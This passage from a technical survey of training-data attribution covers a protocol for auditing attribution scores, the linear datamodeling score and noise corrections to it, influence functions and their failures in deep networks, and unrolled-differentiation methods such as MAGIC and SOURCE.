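The simplest procedure is for the outsider to estimate both errors alone. Estimating the error of the supplied scores to within ε takes order 1/ε² retrainings, and estimating the smallest achievable error with the algorithm of Saunshi and colleagues takes order 1/ε³. Karchmer and colleagues reduce the total to order 1/ε² by giving the company most of the second job:

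1. The outsider draws the correlated subsets that the algorithm needs and sends the company the list, with a random seed for each subset. The outsider secretly marks order 1/ε² of them for checking.
2. The company trains a model on every subset with the given seed, and returns the models along with its scores.
3. The outsider repeats the marked runs and rejects the scores if any of the models doesn't match. If they all match, the outsider uses the company's models to estimate the smallest achievable error.
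4. The outsider trains another order 1/ε² models on subsets that the company has not seen, uses them to measure the error of the supplied scores, and accepts the scores if this error is at most ε/2 above the estimated minimum.

A company might try to hide bad scores by returning fake models that make the outcome look less linear than it is. The list has order 1/ε³ subsets. If the company fakes more than order 1/ε of the models, the fakes make up a fraction of order ε² or more of the list, and 1/ε² random checks will probably find at least one. If it fakes fewer, each average in the algorithm changes by order ε² at most. Dividing by ρ, which is about √ε, gives an error of order ε^1.5 in B_1, which is too small to matter.

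Karchmer and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the outsider will accept near-optimal scores from an honest company and reject scores more than ε from optimal, however much computing power a dishonest company has. Checking many test examples at once requires few extra retrainings, because the number of retrainings grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of test examples. The theorem doesn't give the constants, and it assumes that anyone can reproduce a training run from its seed. Parallel arithmetic on graphics processors can make two such runs differ slightly, in which case the outsider needs a rule for deciding when two models are close enough. An honest company with imprecise estimates may also fail the check if ε is too small.

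The protocol protects contributors as a group better than it protects each one. Halving the scores of the two cat photographs at p = 1/2 raises the error by 1/32, so the outsider can detect it with an ε slightly below 1/32. But if the company gives a score of zero to one contributor whose true coefficient is 0.01, the error rises by only 0.000025, and with an ε that small, 1/ε² is 1.6 billion.

### The linear datamodeling score

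Researchers who compare attribution methods mostly use the LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced because they found problems with the alternatives. Inspecting the highest-scoring training examples is subjective. Comparing the scores with true leave-one-out effects or Shapley values takes too much computation for large models. Tests on a practical task, such as finding mislabelled examples, may depend too much on the details of the task.

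To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for one test example, we draw M random training subsets of a fixed size, train a model on each, and record the outcomes. For each subset, the attribution method's prediction is the sum of its scores for the included examples. We then compute Spearman's rank correlation between the M predictions and the M outcomes. The method's LDS is this correlation averaged over many test examples. Because each correlation uses a single test example, it can't be inflated by differences between easy and hard examples, which can inflate a correlation computed on predictions pooled across examples.

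Computing the LDS takes far fewer retrainings than fitting a regression, because it tests one set of predictions instead of estimating thousands of coefficients. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough, since the average over test examples stabilizes with few models. *dattri* (2024), a software library with a benchmark of attribution methods, uses 50 models, each trained on a different half of the data. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), a study of image generators, trains with three seeds on each of 64 halves of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) trains with several seeds on each of 100 subsets and uses up to 2,000 test examples.

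The LDS is a rank correlation, so it depends on the order of the predictions and not on their size. Halving every score leaves it unchanged. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the scores correctly predict how far the margin will fall if we remove 40 particular images. To check that, we need the squared error, or at least the slope of a line fitted to outcomes against predictions.

A high LDS doesn't prove that the outcome is linear, either. In the sigmoid model, the log-odds are linear in the inclusion variables, but the probability is not. Because the probability always rises with the log-odds, the correct scores still order the subsets perfectly and get an LDS of 1. Interactions that change the order of the subsets do lower the LDS.

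The score also depends on the kind of subset used for testing. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 differ in about 25,000 images, so the difference between their outcomes may combine thousands of small effects. A method that identifies the 20 most important images but gets the rest wrong could have a low LDS and still be useful for choosing images to remove. Similarly, Feldman and Zhang's estimator finds strong pairs of training and test images but predicts outcomes poorly.

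### The highest correlation that summed scores can reach

Even perfect coefficients may have a low LDS, and the Fourier expansion shows how low. It is easiest to start with the ordinary correlation and independent draws. Let s_i be the scores that a method returns and θ_i the best coefficients. The terms of degree 2 and above are uncorrelated with every inclusion variable, so the covariance between the summed scores and the outcome depends only on the linear part and equals p(1−p) Σ_i s_i θ_i. The variance of the summed scores is p(1−p) Σ_i s_i², and the variance of the outcome is B_1 + B_≥2, where B_≥2 is the total weight at degree 2 and above. Since B_1 = p(1−p) Σ_i θ_i², dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

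correlation = cos(s, θ) × √(B_1 / (B_1 + B_≥2)).

Here cos(s, θ) is Σ_i s_i θ_i divided by √(Σ_i s_i² × Σ_i θ_i²). It is 1 if the scores are proportional to the best coefficients and lower otherwise. (With subsets of a fixed size, one first subtracts the average from the scores and from the coefficients.)

The square root is therefore an upper limit for any method that sums scores. For the two cat photographs, the limit is 0.82 at p = 1/2 and 0.43 at p = 0.9. Even a limit of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained.

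To convert this into a rank correlation, Vary and colleagues assume that predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. An ordinary correlation r then corresponds to a rank correlation of (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which is lower than r by less than 0.02. Across 220 combinations of dataset, attribution method and number of seeds, the measured rank correlations differed from this formula's values by less than 0.006, though other tests showed that the data weren't exactly normal. The approximation fails for some outcomes, such as those in the sigmoid model, where the rank correlation can be 1 when the ordinary correlation is well below 1.

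### How much retraining noise lowers the score

Retraining noise lowers the ceiling further. Let λ be the noise variance divided by the variance of f(z) between subsets. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty in the regression.) If we average the outcome over R seeds, the noise adds λ/R times the variance between subsets. The noise is independent of the scores, so the covariance doesn't change, and the correlation becomes

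correlation with the R-seed averages = correlation with f(z) × 1/√(1 + λ/R).

Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904 for measurement errors in general. Training on more subsets doesn't remove it, because the outcomes for the added subsets are just as noisy.

Vary and colleagues measured λ for three tasks by training models on random halves of each training set. They trained ResNet-9 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 300 subsets and 40 seeds per subset. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI to predict whether a sentence answers a question, and the smallest version of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both of these tasks used 400 subsets and 20 seeds per subset. The next table gives the median λ over test examples and the factor that follows from it.

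| Task | λ | Factor with 1 seed | Factor with 5 seeds | Factor with 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, using five seeds, as Park and colleagues did, raises the factor from 0.48 to 0.77, and reaching 0.95 takes 32 seeds. The two language tasks are probably less noisy because their models all start from the same pretrained weights, while each CIFAR-10 network starts from different random weights.

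For a given test example, the factor is the same for every set of scores, so noise makes all attribution methods look worse and closer together but shouldn't usually change their order. It also makes correlations from different studies hard to compare. A method with a correlation of 0.50 with f(z) on CIFAR-10 would get 0.24 in a study with one seed per subset, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with twenty.

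The ratio λ also depends on the size of the subsets, because it compares the noise with the variance between subsets. If an outcome is linear, this variance is p(1−p) Σ_i θ_i², which shrinks as p approaches 1. If the coefficients and the noise on CIFAR-10 stayed the same while p rose from 50% to 99%, λ would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and the one-seed factor would fall to 0.11. Noise therefore makes predictions hardest to test when only a few examples are removed from the full training set, which is a case people often want to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom avoided this problem in their tests of 1% deletions by fixing the seed.

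### Correcting the score

Averaging over more seeds reduces the bias from noise, but it takes a lot of compute. With 600 networks, one can train on 300 subsets with two seeds each, which leaves a lot of noise in the outcomes, or on 30 subsets with 20 seeds each, which leaves few subsets for estimating a correlation.

Vary and colleagues keep the number of seeds small and correct for the noise afterwards. They calculate the variance between seeds within each subset and average it over the subsets to estimate the noise variance. They then subtract this estimate, divided by R, from the variance of the R-seed averages. This gives an estimate of the variance of f(z), which they use in the formula for the correlation.

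For example, suppose the noise variance is 3.43 and the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.715. Subtracting 3.43/2 leaves a variance of 1. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 × √2.715, or 0.49.

On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging over 20 seeds. According to the bounds that Vary and colleagues prove, halving the error takes about four times as many networks with the correction, but about eight times as many with plain averaging, even with the best number of seeds.

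Comparing a new method with published five-seed results requires the biased score, not the corrected one. Two seeds are also enough to estimate the biased score, by estimating the noise-free correlation and λ and then multiplying the correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/5). On the three tasks, this was as accurate as five-seed averaging and took about two to five times fewer retrainings.

A smaller bias comes from the number of subsets. When the true rank correlation is positive, the estimate from M subsets is too low on average. For moderate correlations, the shortfall is about 1/(M+1) of the true value, which is 20% with four subsets and 2% with 50. Averaging over 2,000 test examples removes much of the random error but none of this bias, so in the CIFAR-10 experiments the bias was most of what remained. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that Hoeffding published in 1948,

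corrected rank correlation = ((M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall) / (M − 2).

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs of subsets that have the same order in the predictions and the outcomes, minus the share that have opposite orders. For TRAK scores on CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary one was with 96. With four subsets, the corrected estimate's typical error was 3.2% of the score. Each subset's outcome was averaged over 40 seeds, so even four subsets required training 160 networks.

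The scores can also be noisy. TRAK and similar methods calculate scores from trained models, and different seeds give different scores, so researchers usually average the scores from several models. Vary and colleagues estimate how much the scores differ between models and use this to predict how the LDS will improve with more models. Their predictions usually required scores from only two models, though TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five, and were within 0.008 of the measured values. An evaluation shouldn't correct for this noise as it does for retraining noise. The noise is a fault in the scores and affects anyone who uses them.

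### Finding out why a score is low

A low LDS can have three causes: retraining noise, an outcome that isn't close to linear, or bad scores. Each corresponds to one factor in the formula,

correlation = cos(s, θ) × √(B_1 / (B_1 + B_≥2)) × 1/√(1 + λ/R),

so we can tell them apart by measuring the last two factors and calculating the first.

Suppose a method gets 0.30 on a test image with λ = 3.43 and five seeds per subset, and for simplicity treat this as an ordinary correlation. Dividing by 0.77 gives a noise-free correlation of 0.39. If 80% of the outcome's variance is linear, the ceiling is 0.89, and cos(s, θ) is 0.39/0.89, or 0.44. Most of the shortfall then comes from the scores, and a better attribution method could more than double the result. But if only 16% of the variance is linear, the ceiling is 0.40. The scores are then nearly optimal, and only a model with interactions could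 predict much better.

Measuring the noise takes only two seeds per subset. The linear share is harder to measure. The algorithm of Saunshi and colleagues can estimate it if we divide by the variance instead of h(1), but a precise estimate takes many pairs of subsets. The noise-corrected correlation of an already fitted datamodel on new subsets gives a lower bound on the ceiling. If the datamodel reaches 0.7 and another method reaches 0.39 on the same subsets, nonlinearity can't explain the difference, because both methods predict with sums.

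The published measurements can't yet be combined in this way for CIFAR-10. Saunshi and colleagues estimated the nonlinear weight with a pool of 10,000 images and divided it by h(1), while Vary and colleagues measured the noise with the full pool of 50,000.

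## How do influence functions relate to the fitted linear function?

Fitting a datamodel takes thousands of retrainings, because the regression needs outcomes from many different subsets. An influence function gets its coefficients from derivatives at the full training pool. Both methods give a constant plus one coefficient per example, and people use both to predict what would happen without certain examples. But the datamodel approximates outcomes across many subsets, while the influence function approximates them near the full pool, so the two can give different coefficients for the same example even when both are calculated correctly.

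To take a derivative, we have to let inclusion vary continuously. Let z_i be the weight that multiplies example i's loss during training. A weight of 1 is ordinary inclusion, 0 is removal, and at 0.9 the example counts slightly less than the others. The first-order Taylor expansion of the outcome around the full pool is

g(z) = f(1, …, 1) + Σ_i d_i (z_i − 1), with d_i = ∂f/∂z_i at z = (1, …, 1).

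The derivative d_i is the influence of example i, and the predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their influences. This linear approximation is exact at the full pool and usually gets less accurate further from it. A datamodel is the linear function with the smallest average squared error over random subsets, often half the size of the pool, and need not be exact at any of them.

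### The classical formula

Suppose training finds the parameters w that minimise the weighted total loss, Σ_j z_j ℓ_j(w), where ℓ_j is the loss on example j. Suppose also that the total loss is strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum. The slope there is zero:

Σ_j z_j ∇ℓ_j(w) = 0.

If z_i changes slightly, the minimum has to move so that the sum stays zero. Differentiating with respect to z_i gives

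∇ℓ_i(w) + H (dw/dz_i) = 0, where H = Σ_j z_j ∇²ℓ_j(w).

The matrix H is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the total loss and measures how sharply it curves in each direction. Solving for dw/dz_i and applying the chain rule to an outcome m(w) gives

d_i = −∇m(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(w).

The last factor, ∇ℓ_i, is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss on the other examples has little curvature. The first factor, ∇m, converts the parameter change into a change in the outcome.

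The formula comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into wide use in machine learning. (Koh and Liang minimise the average loss instead of the total, so a factor of 1/N appears in a different place.) In a test that shows why the Hessian matters, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help the classifier recognise a given test 7, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap. Including the Hessian shows that many training 7s are harmful, because by the classifier's measure they are very different from the test image.

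### Four data points

We can check the formula's accuracy by hand on a small regression. We fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to four points by minimising half the squared error. The outcome is the slope w, which is also the prediction at x = 1. The best slope is Σxy/Σx² = 25/25 = 1, and the Hessian is the single number Σx² = 25. The influence of each point is x(y − x)/25.

| Point | x | y | Influence | Predicted slope without it | Exact slope without it |
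|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.917 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.810 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −0.08 | 1.08 | 1.095 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −0.16 | 1.16 | 1.444 |

The prediction is good for A and poor for D. The exact change is the predicted change divided by 1 − x²/25, where x²/25 is the point's share of the total curvature, which is 4% for A and 64% for D. Removing D leaves much less curvature, but the formula uses the Hessian with D still in it, so it underestimates the change.

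In a large pool, most examples contribute only a tiny share of the curvature. Koh and Liang tested influence-function predictions with a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. For one test digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest influences and retrained the model without each one separately. The changes in test loss closely matched the predictions.

### Dropping half the data

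If we drop C and D, the influence function predicts a slope of 1 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.24, but the exact slope is 2.2.

A datamodel fitted to the slopes of all six two-point training sets has coefficients of 0.28 for A, 0.47 for B, −0.28 for C and −0.47 for D. It predicts 1.92 for the set of A and B, which is much closer. But its coefficients poorly predict the effects of small changes to the full set. They predict that removing A lowers the slope by 0.28, but the slope actually falls by 0.083.

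The two linear functions rank the points in the same order, but the datamodel's coefficients are about three times as large. Part of this difference comes from the size of the subsets rather than from interactions between examples. Suppose the outcome is the average of some number y_i over the included examples, and let ȳ be the average over the whole pool. On subsets of a fixed size αN, this outcome is exactly linear with coefficients (y_i − ȳ)/(αN), while the influences are (y_i − ȳ)/N. At α = 1/2, the influences are half as large as the coefficients, because each example counts twice as much in a half-size training set as in the full pool.

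The influence function therefore predicts only half of the outcome's change from ȳ when we drop half the data, 80% when we drop a fifth, and 99% when we drop 1%. Its LDS is 1 each time, because the predictions are in the same order as the outcomes. So if a trained network behaves like an average, influences can rank random halves of the pool perfectly but get the size of every difference in outcome wrong.

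Redundancy in the training data causes influence functions and datamodels to disagree in ways that rescaling can't fix. An influence function approximates leave-one-out scores, which are zero for all ten interchangeable planes, so it gives each plane little or no influence, even though the outcome collapses if all ten are removed. A datamodel fitted at p = 0.1 gives each of them a large coefficient. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the expansion for cases where removing a group changes the parameters a lot.

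The two approximations therefore agree, up to scale, when each example contributes little to the curvature and its effect doesn't depend much on which others are present. Whether this holds depends on how the outcome function behaves between the full pool and the subsets in question, so one derivative at the full pool isn't enough to test it.

### What breaks in a deep network

The derivation requires the total loss to have a single minimum and training to reach it. A ResNet-9 with ten million parameters trained on 50,000 images satisfies neither condition. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss has zero curvature in some directions and H has no inverse. People also stop training before the slope reaches zero, where the curvature can be negative in some directions.

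The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix with no negative curvatures, and then add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction (damping). Damping makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes what the formula estimates.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts and measured each. Two are errors of calculation. The formula replaces a curved response by a straight line, and the software only approximately solves the equations that involve H. These two errors turned out to be small. Most of the gap came from three ways in which the formula departs from the question of what retraining would do:

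- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. With many minima, the two can end in different places.
- **Damping.** Adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to penalising movement away from the trained parameters.
- **Early stopping.** If a network hasn't converged, training it further without example i changes it mainly because it has trained for longer. The formula leaves out this effect of extra training.

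Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that the formula does answer. Let ŵ be the trained parameters. Find the w that minimises

(1/N) Σ_j D_j(w, ŵ) − (1/N) ℓ_i(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − ŵ‖²,

where D_j measures how far the prediction on training example j has moved from the trained network's prediction. The first term keeps the predictions where they are, the second rewards doing worse on example i, and the third keeps the parameters close to ŵ. They call the solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), after the type of distance that D_j uses. In plain words, it describes how this network would change if we made it forget example i while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

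To test this, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on handwritten digits. For each deletion, they compared the estimated change in test loss with three actual changes. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
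| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, unrelated numbers would often give correlations of around 0.2 or −0.2, so the correlations in the first column are indistinguishable from zero. Those in the last column are well above 0.2 for every network. Earlier evidence for influence functions in neural networks fits this pattern. Koh and Liang tested a convolutional network by removing one image at a time and continuing training from the existing parameters, which is closer to what the formula describes than retraining from scratch.

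Bae and colleagues reject the claim that influence functions are fragile and conclude that they accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF. They also show that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. This doesn't help with predicting f(z), however, because f(z) is the outcome of training on a different dataset from scratch, and the first column shows almost no relation between influence estimates and that outcome. The error from the linear approximation also rose sharply as they removed more examples.

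### Making the curvature manageable

Even the modified formula is impractical to apply directly. With ten million parameters, H has 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided forming the full matrix by using iterative algorithms that need only the product of H with a vector. Computing this product takes about as much computation as computing a gradient. Later methods simplify the problem further.

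**TRAK** treats a trained network as linear in its parameters and shortens the gradients. For a classifier, the linear version is a logistic regression, for which the classical formula works well. Its features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter. Each example has millions of these features, so Park and colleagues multiply them by a random matrix to reduce them to perhaps a few thousand numbers. This approximately preserves the dot products between vectors, which the formula uses. With 4,000 numbers per example, the curvature matrix has only 16 million entries, so a computer can invert it directly.

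**EK-FAC** keeps the gradients at full length but gives the curvature a special structure, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. In an ordinary layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC treats these vectors as statistically independent and ignores curvature between layers. Each layer's curvature then factors into one matrix for the inputs and another for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million each, and only the two smaller matrices need to be inverted. EK-FAC then remeasures the curvature along each direction given by this factorisation, which corrects part of the error.

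Zhu and Cangelosi argue that, in large models, EK-FAC has a much smaller error than one of the iterative algorithms. Their analysis assumes that the true curvature has the same principal directions as the approximation, and those directions are the part the factorisation is most likely to get wrong. Even a perfect inverse would bring the estimate closer only to the PBRF.

These approximations make it practical to compute influence scores for language-model pretraining, where retraining on hundreds of subsets is infeasible. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) devised a check that needs far fewer training runs. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself". They then selected test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, and looked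 at which training sentences got high influence scores for them.

The GPT-2-style models were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many lacked the property itself. The number that lacked it varied with the property, the model's size and the approximation. The scores could still be right, because a sentence without a reflexive pronoun can help a model learn to use one. The test also examines only which sentences score highly, so it can't show whether the scores predict the size of any change.

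### Differentiating through the training run

The problems with the starting point and early stopping arise because the classical formula looks only at the end of training. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the effect of an example's weight through every step. In gradient descent with step size η, a step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η Σ_j z_j ∇ℓ_j(w_t).

Let r_t be the derivative of w_t with respect to z_i. Differentiating the step gives

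r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t − η∇ℓ_i(w_t).

The first term carries forward example i's earlier effects, which shrink in directions where the loss curves upwards. The second term adds the example's direct effect at this step. This calculation doesn't require a single minimum or a finished training run.

The recursion also shows where the classical formula comes from. Suppose the curvature and the gradient of example i stay constant for K steps. In a direction with curvature h, where that gradient has the component g, the recursion started from r = 0 gives

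r = −g × (1 − (1 − ηh)^K) / h.

If the run is long and the step size is not too large, the bracket approaches 1 and r approaches the classical answer, −g/h. In a nearly flat direction, r is about −ηKg, whereas the classical answer grows without limit as h approaches zero. Stopping after K steps therefore works much like damping, except that the training run determines the amount of damping.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general result for training with random batches. Under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough, even if the loss isn't convex. This helps explain why the classical formula is useful at all for deep networks. However, the theorem applies to long training, and practical runs are often short.

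**SOURCE** is a compromise between the two approaches. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature within each as stationary. The recursion then has a solution much like the one above, and a few saved checkpoints are enough. The experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* used six checkpoints. Segments also allow training to be analysed in stages. When a model learns from one dataset and then another, the classical formula assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, although the second stage may have erased part of what the model learned in the first. SOURCE also assumes that gradients and curvature are independent within each segment, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes.

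MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the derivative exactly. It starts at the end of training with the gradient of the outcome with respect to the final parameters and works backwards. At each step, it records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the outcome through that step, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. One backward pass gives the influences of all N training examples on one outcome. Storing all T intermediate states would take too much space, so the algorithm keeps only about log T of them at any time and recomputes the others as needed.

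### How well the exact derivative predicts

In the tests of random 1% deletions with a fixed seed, MAGIC's predictions had rank correlations of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, which Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions and tested on multiple-choice exam questions. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least a factor of ten.

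The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, which are usually meant to predict the average over seeds. The 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of how well TRAK or EK-FAC would predict f(z), but it does show that they predict a single CIFAR-10 network poorly.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reimplemented several methods in *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution, and compared them on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used 400 retrained models and 50 test passages. TrackStar, in the last row, is the influence-based method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*.

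| Method | How it obtains the influences | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through every step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximate derivative through a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Classical formula with factored curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Classical formula with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The methods rank by how closely each follows the training run. MAGIC's much higher score also shows that, for this task, a linear function of the training subset can predict almost everything about a single run. The other methods' low scores, which could have been due to nonlinearity, therefore come from bad coefficients.

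That conclusion holds only for subsets close to the full pool. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC's predictions get worse as the deleted share rises to 20%. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ten seeds and 300 retrained models for each deletion size. The average rank correlation was 0.91 for 1% deletions and 0.78 for 5%. For a GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on short children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both sizes. This model started from pretrained parameters and was fine-tuned on only 2,048 examples, so its parameters probably moved much less than those of a network trained from scratch.

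The fall in rank correlation from 0.91 to 0.78 means that the effects of individual images change as others are removed. Scale can't explain it, because if the network behaved like an average, the influences would be too small by 5% for a 5% deletion, but the predictions would still be in perfect order. Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as "in some sense optimal among linear predictors". That is fair for tiny deletions, but for large ones the linear function with the smallest average error is by definition a regression on subsets of that size, and an exact derivative at the full pool may be far from it.

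Most of these tests use random deletions, but Quirke and colleagues also tried a targeted one. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly of text related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a test of biosecurity knowledge. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the tokens and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The scores are therefore still useful for choosing which tokens to remove when removing 10% of them, though this comparison doesn't show whether they also predicted the size of the rise.

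### Smoothness

An exact derivative helps only if the outcome changes steadily as an example's weight changes. Suppose that in a certain run the outcome depends on the weight of example i as

z_i + 0.01 sin(1000 z_i).

Removing the example lowers the outcome by 1.01, but the derivative at z_i = 1 is 6.6 because it includes the slope of a tiny ripple. The derivative is calculated correctly but is useless for predicting the effect of removing the example.

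Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights cause only small changes in the derivative. In a smooth run, doubling a small change in weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and according to Ilyas and Engstrom, no method that adds up scores can predict a single run of such a recipe well. One can often find a smooth variant of a recipe, but this takes work. A simpler option is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The influences then leave out what the network learned in those first steps.

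Quirke and colleagues call MAGIC sensitive to a small constant in Adam, a widely used optimiser, and had to choose the constant's value themselves. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When that average is close to zero, a slight change in the data can change the step a great deal. The constant, which is added under the square root, prevents this.

A datamodel doesn't need smoothness in the same sense. If different seeds shift the ripple by random amounts, the ripple averages out and f(z) is a straight line with slope 1. Regression on averaged outcomes would find that slope, even though the derivatives of single runs would range from −9 to 11 and so wouldn't be useful estimates of it.

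### The cost for each test example

Each backward pass of MAGIC handles one outcome and takes three to five times as much compute as training the network, so attributing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take the compute of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. The datamodels of Ilyas, Park and colleagues used 300,000 half-size runs, equivalent to roughly 150,000 full-size ones. MAGIC therefore needs less compute even for the whole test set, though it describes one seed instead of the average over seeds. TRAK and EK-FAC spend most of their compute on the training examples, which they process once for all test images. They took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single test image, but each further image adds little time.

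Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for many test examples by mixing their losses. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute the influences on a weighted sum of test losses as easily as on a single loss. For example, the influences for 500 test images form a table with one row per image, and 50 backward passes give 50 mixtures of the rows. The method then approximates each row by the closest combination of these mixtures. Finding these combinations takes one additional forward pass through training per mixture.

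They propose two rules for choosing the mixtures. MAGE is designed to reproduce the table as a whole, so it concentrates on the test images with the largest influences. SPELL gives every test image equal importance, which suits the LDS because a rank correlation ignores the size of the influences. The next table gives their results for 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 1% deletions.

| Method | LDS with 50 passes | LDS with 100 passes |
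|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Random mixtures | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Best 50 or 100 directions, found from the full table | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The full table takes 500 passes and gives 0.91. Cutting the number of passes to 50 therefore lowers the score by almost two-thirds. Better mixtures wouldn't help much, since even the best directions reach 0.39 with 50 passes, and finding them requires computing the whole table first.

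This is probably because different test images depend on the training set in mostly unrelated ways. If the 500 rows had nothing in common, 50 mixtures could capture on average a tenth of each row's squared length. The resulting predictions would correlate with the full table's at about √0.1, or 0.32, which corresponds to an LDS of about 0.29. SPELL does only slightly better. Sketching also lowers the score substantially on the children's stories, where SPELL reached 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100, compared with over 0.99 for the full table.

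### From one run to the distribution of runs

MAGIC computes influences for one seed. If the runs are smooth, averaging these influences over many seeds gives the derivative of f(z), the average outcome. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same calculations to predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models, not only the average.

They train many networks with different seeds and compute the influence of example i in each by unrolled differentiation. Subtracting each network's influence from its outcome predicts that network's outcome without the example. They can compare the distributions of predicted and original outcomes in several ways. The difference in means is the usual influence. The difference in variances shows whether the example makes training more or less repeatable. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far the outcomes have to move to turn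 one distribution into the other.

For example, suppose two seeds give margins of 1 and 3 on the cat photograph, and the influences of a certain training image in these runs are −1 and +1. Without the image, the predicted margins are both 2, so the mean stays at 2 but the variance between seeds falls to zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used their method to look for training images of handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean only a little, and retraining without those images produced the predicted changes.

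## When do the effects of a group of examples fail to add up?

Fitted datamodels and influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up one number per example. The sum is right only if each example's effect stays the same when others in the group are removed. Otherwise, it can overestimate or underestimate the group's effect.

Redundant examples can substitute for each other, so removing them together lowers the outcome by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing either of the two near-identical cat photographs from the full pool changes nothing, but removing both lowers the outcome from 1 to 0. Complementary examples work only in combination, so removing them together lowers the outcome by less than the sum. If a network recognises the cat only when trained on both of two images, removing either one lowers the outcome by 1, and removing both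 also lowers it by 1, although the separate effects sum to 2.

### The exact average effect of removing a group

Suppose we draw a random training subset with inclusion probability p and delete every member of a group G that happens to be in it. Deleting example i sets z_i to 0, so its centred variable becomes

u_i = −p / √(p(1−p)) = −√(p/(1−p)).

The variables of the examples outside G still average to zero. When we average the Fourier expansion over random subsets, every term with a member outside G therefore vanishes, and the mean outcome after the deletion is

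Σ_{S⊆G} c_S (−√(p/(1−p)))^|S|.

The term for the empty set is c_0, the mean outcome before the deletion. Subtracting the whole sum from c_0 gives the group-effect theorem of Saunshi and colleagues:

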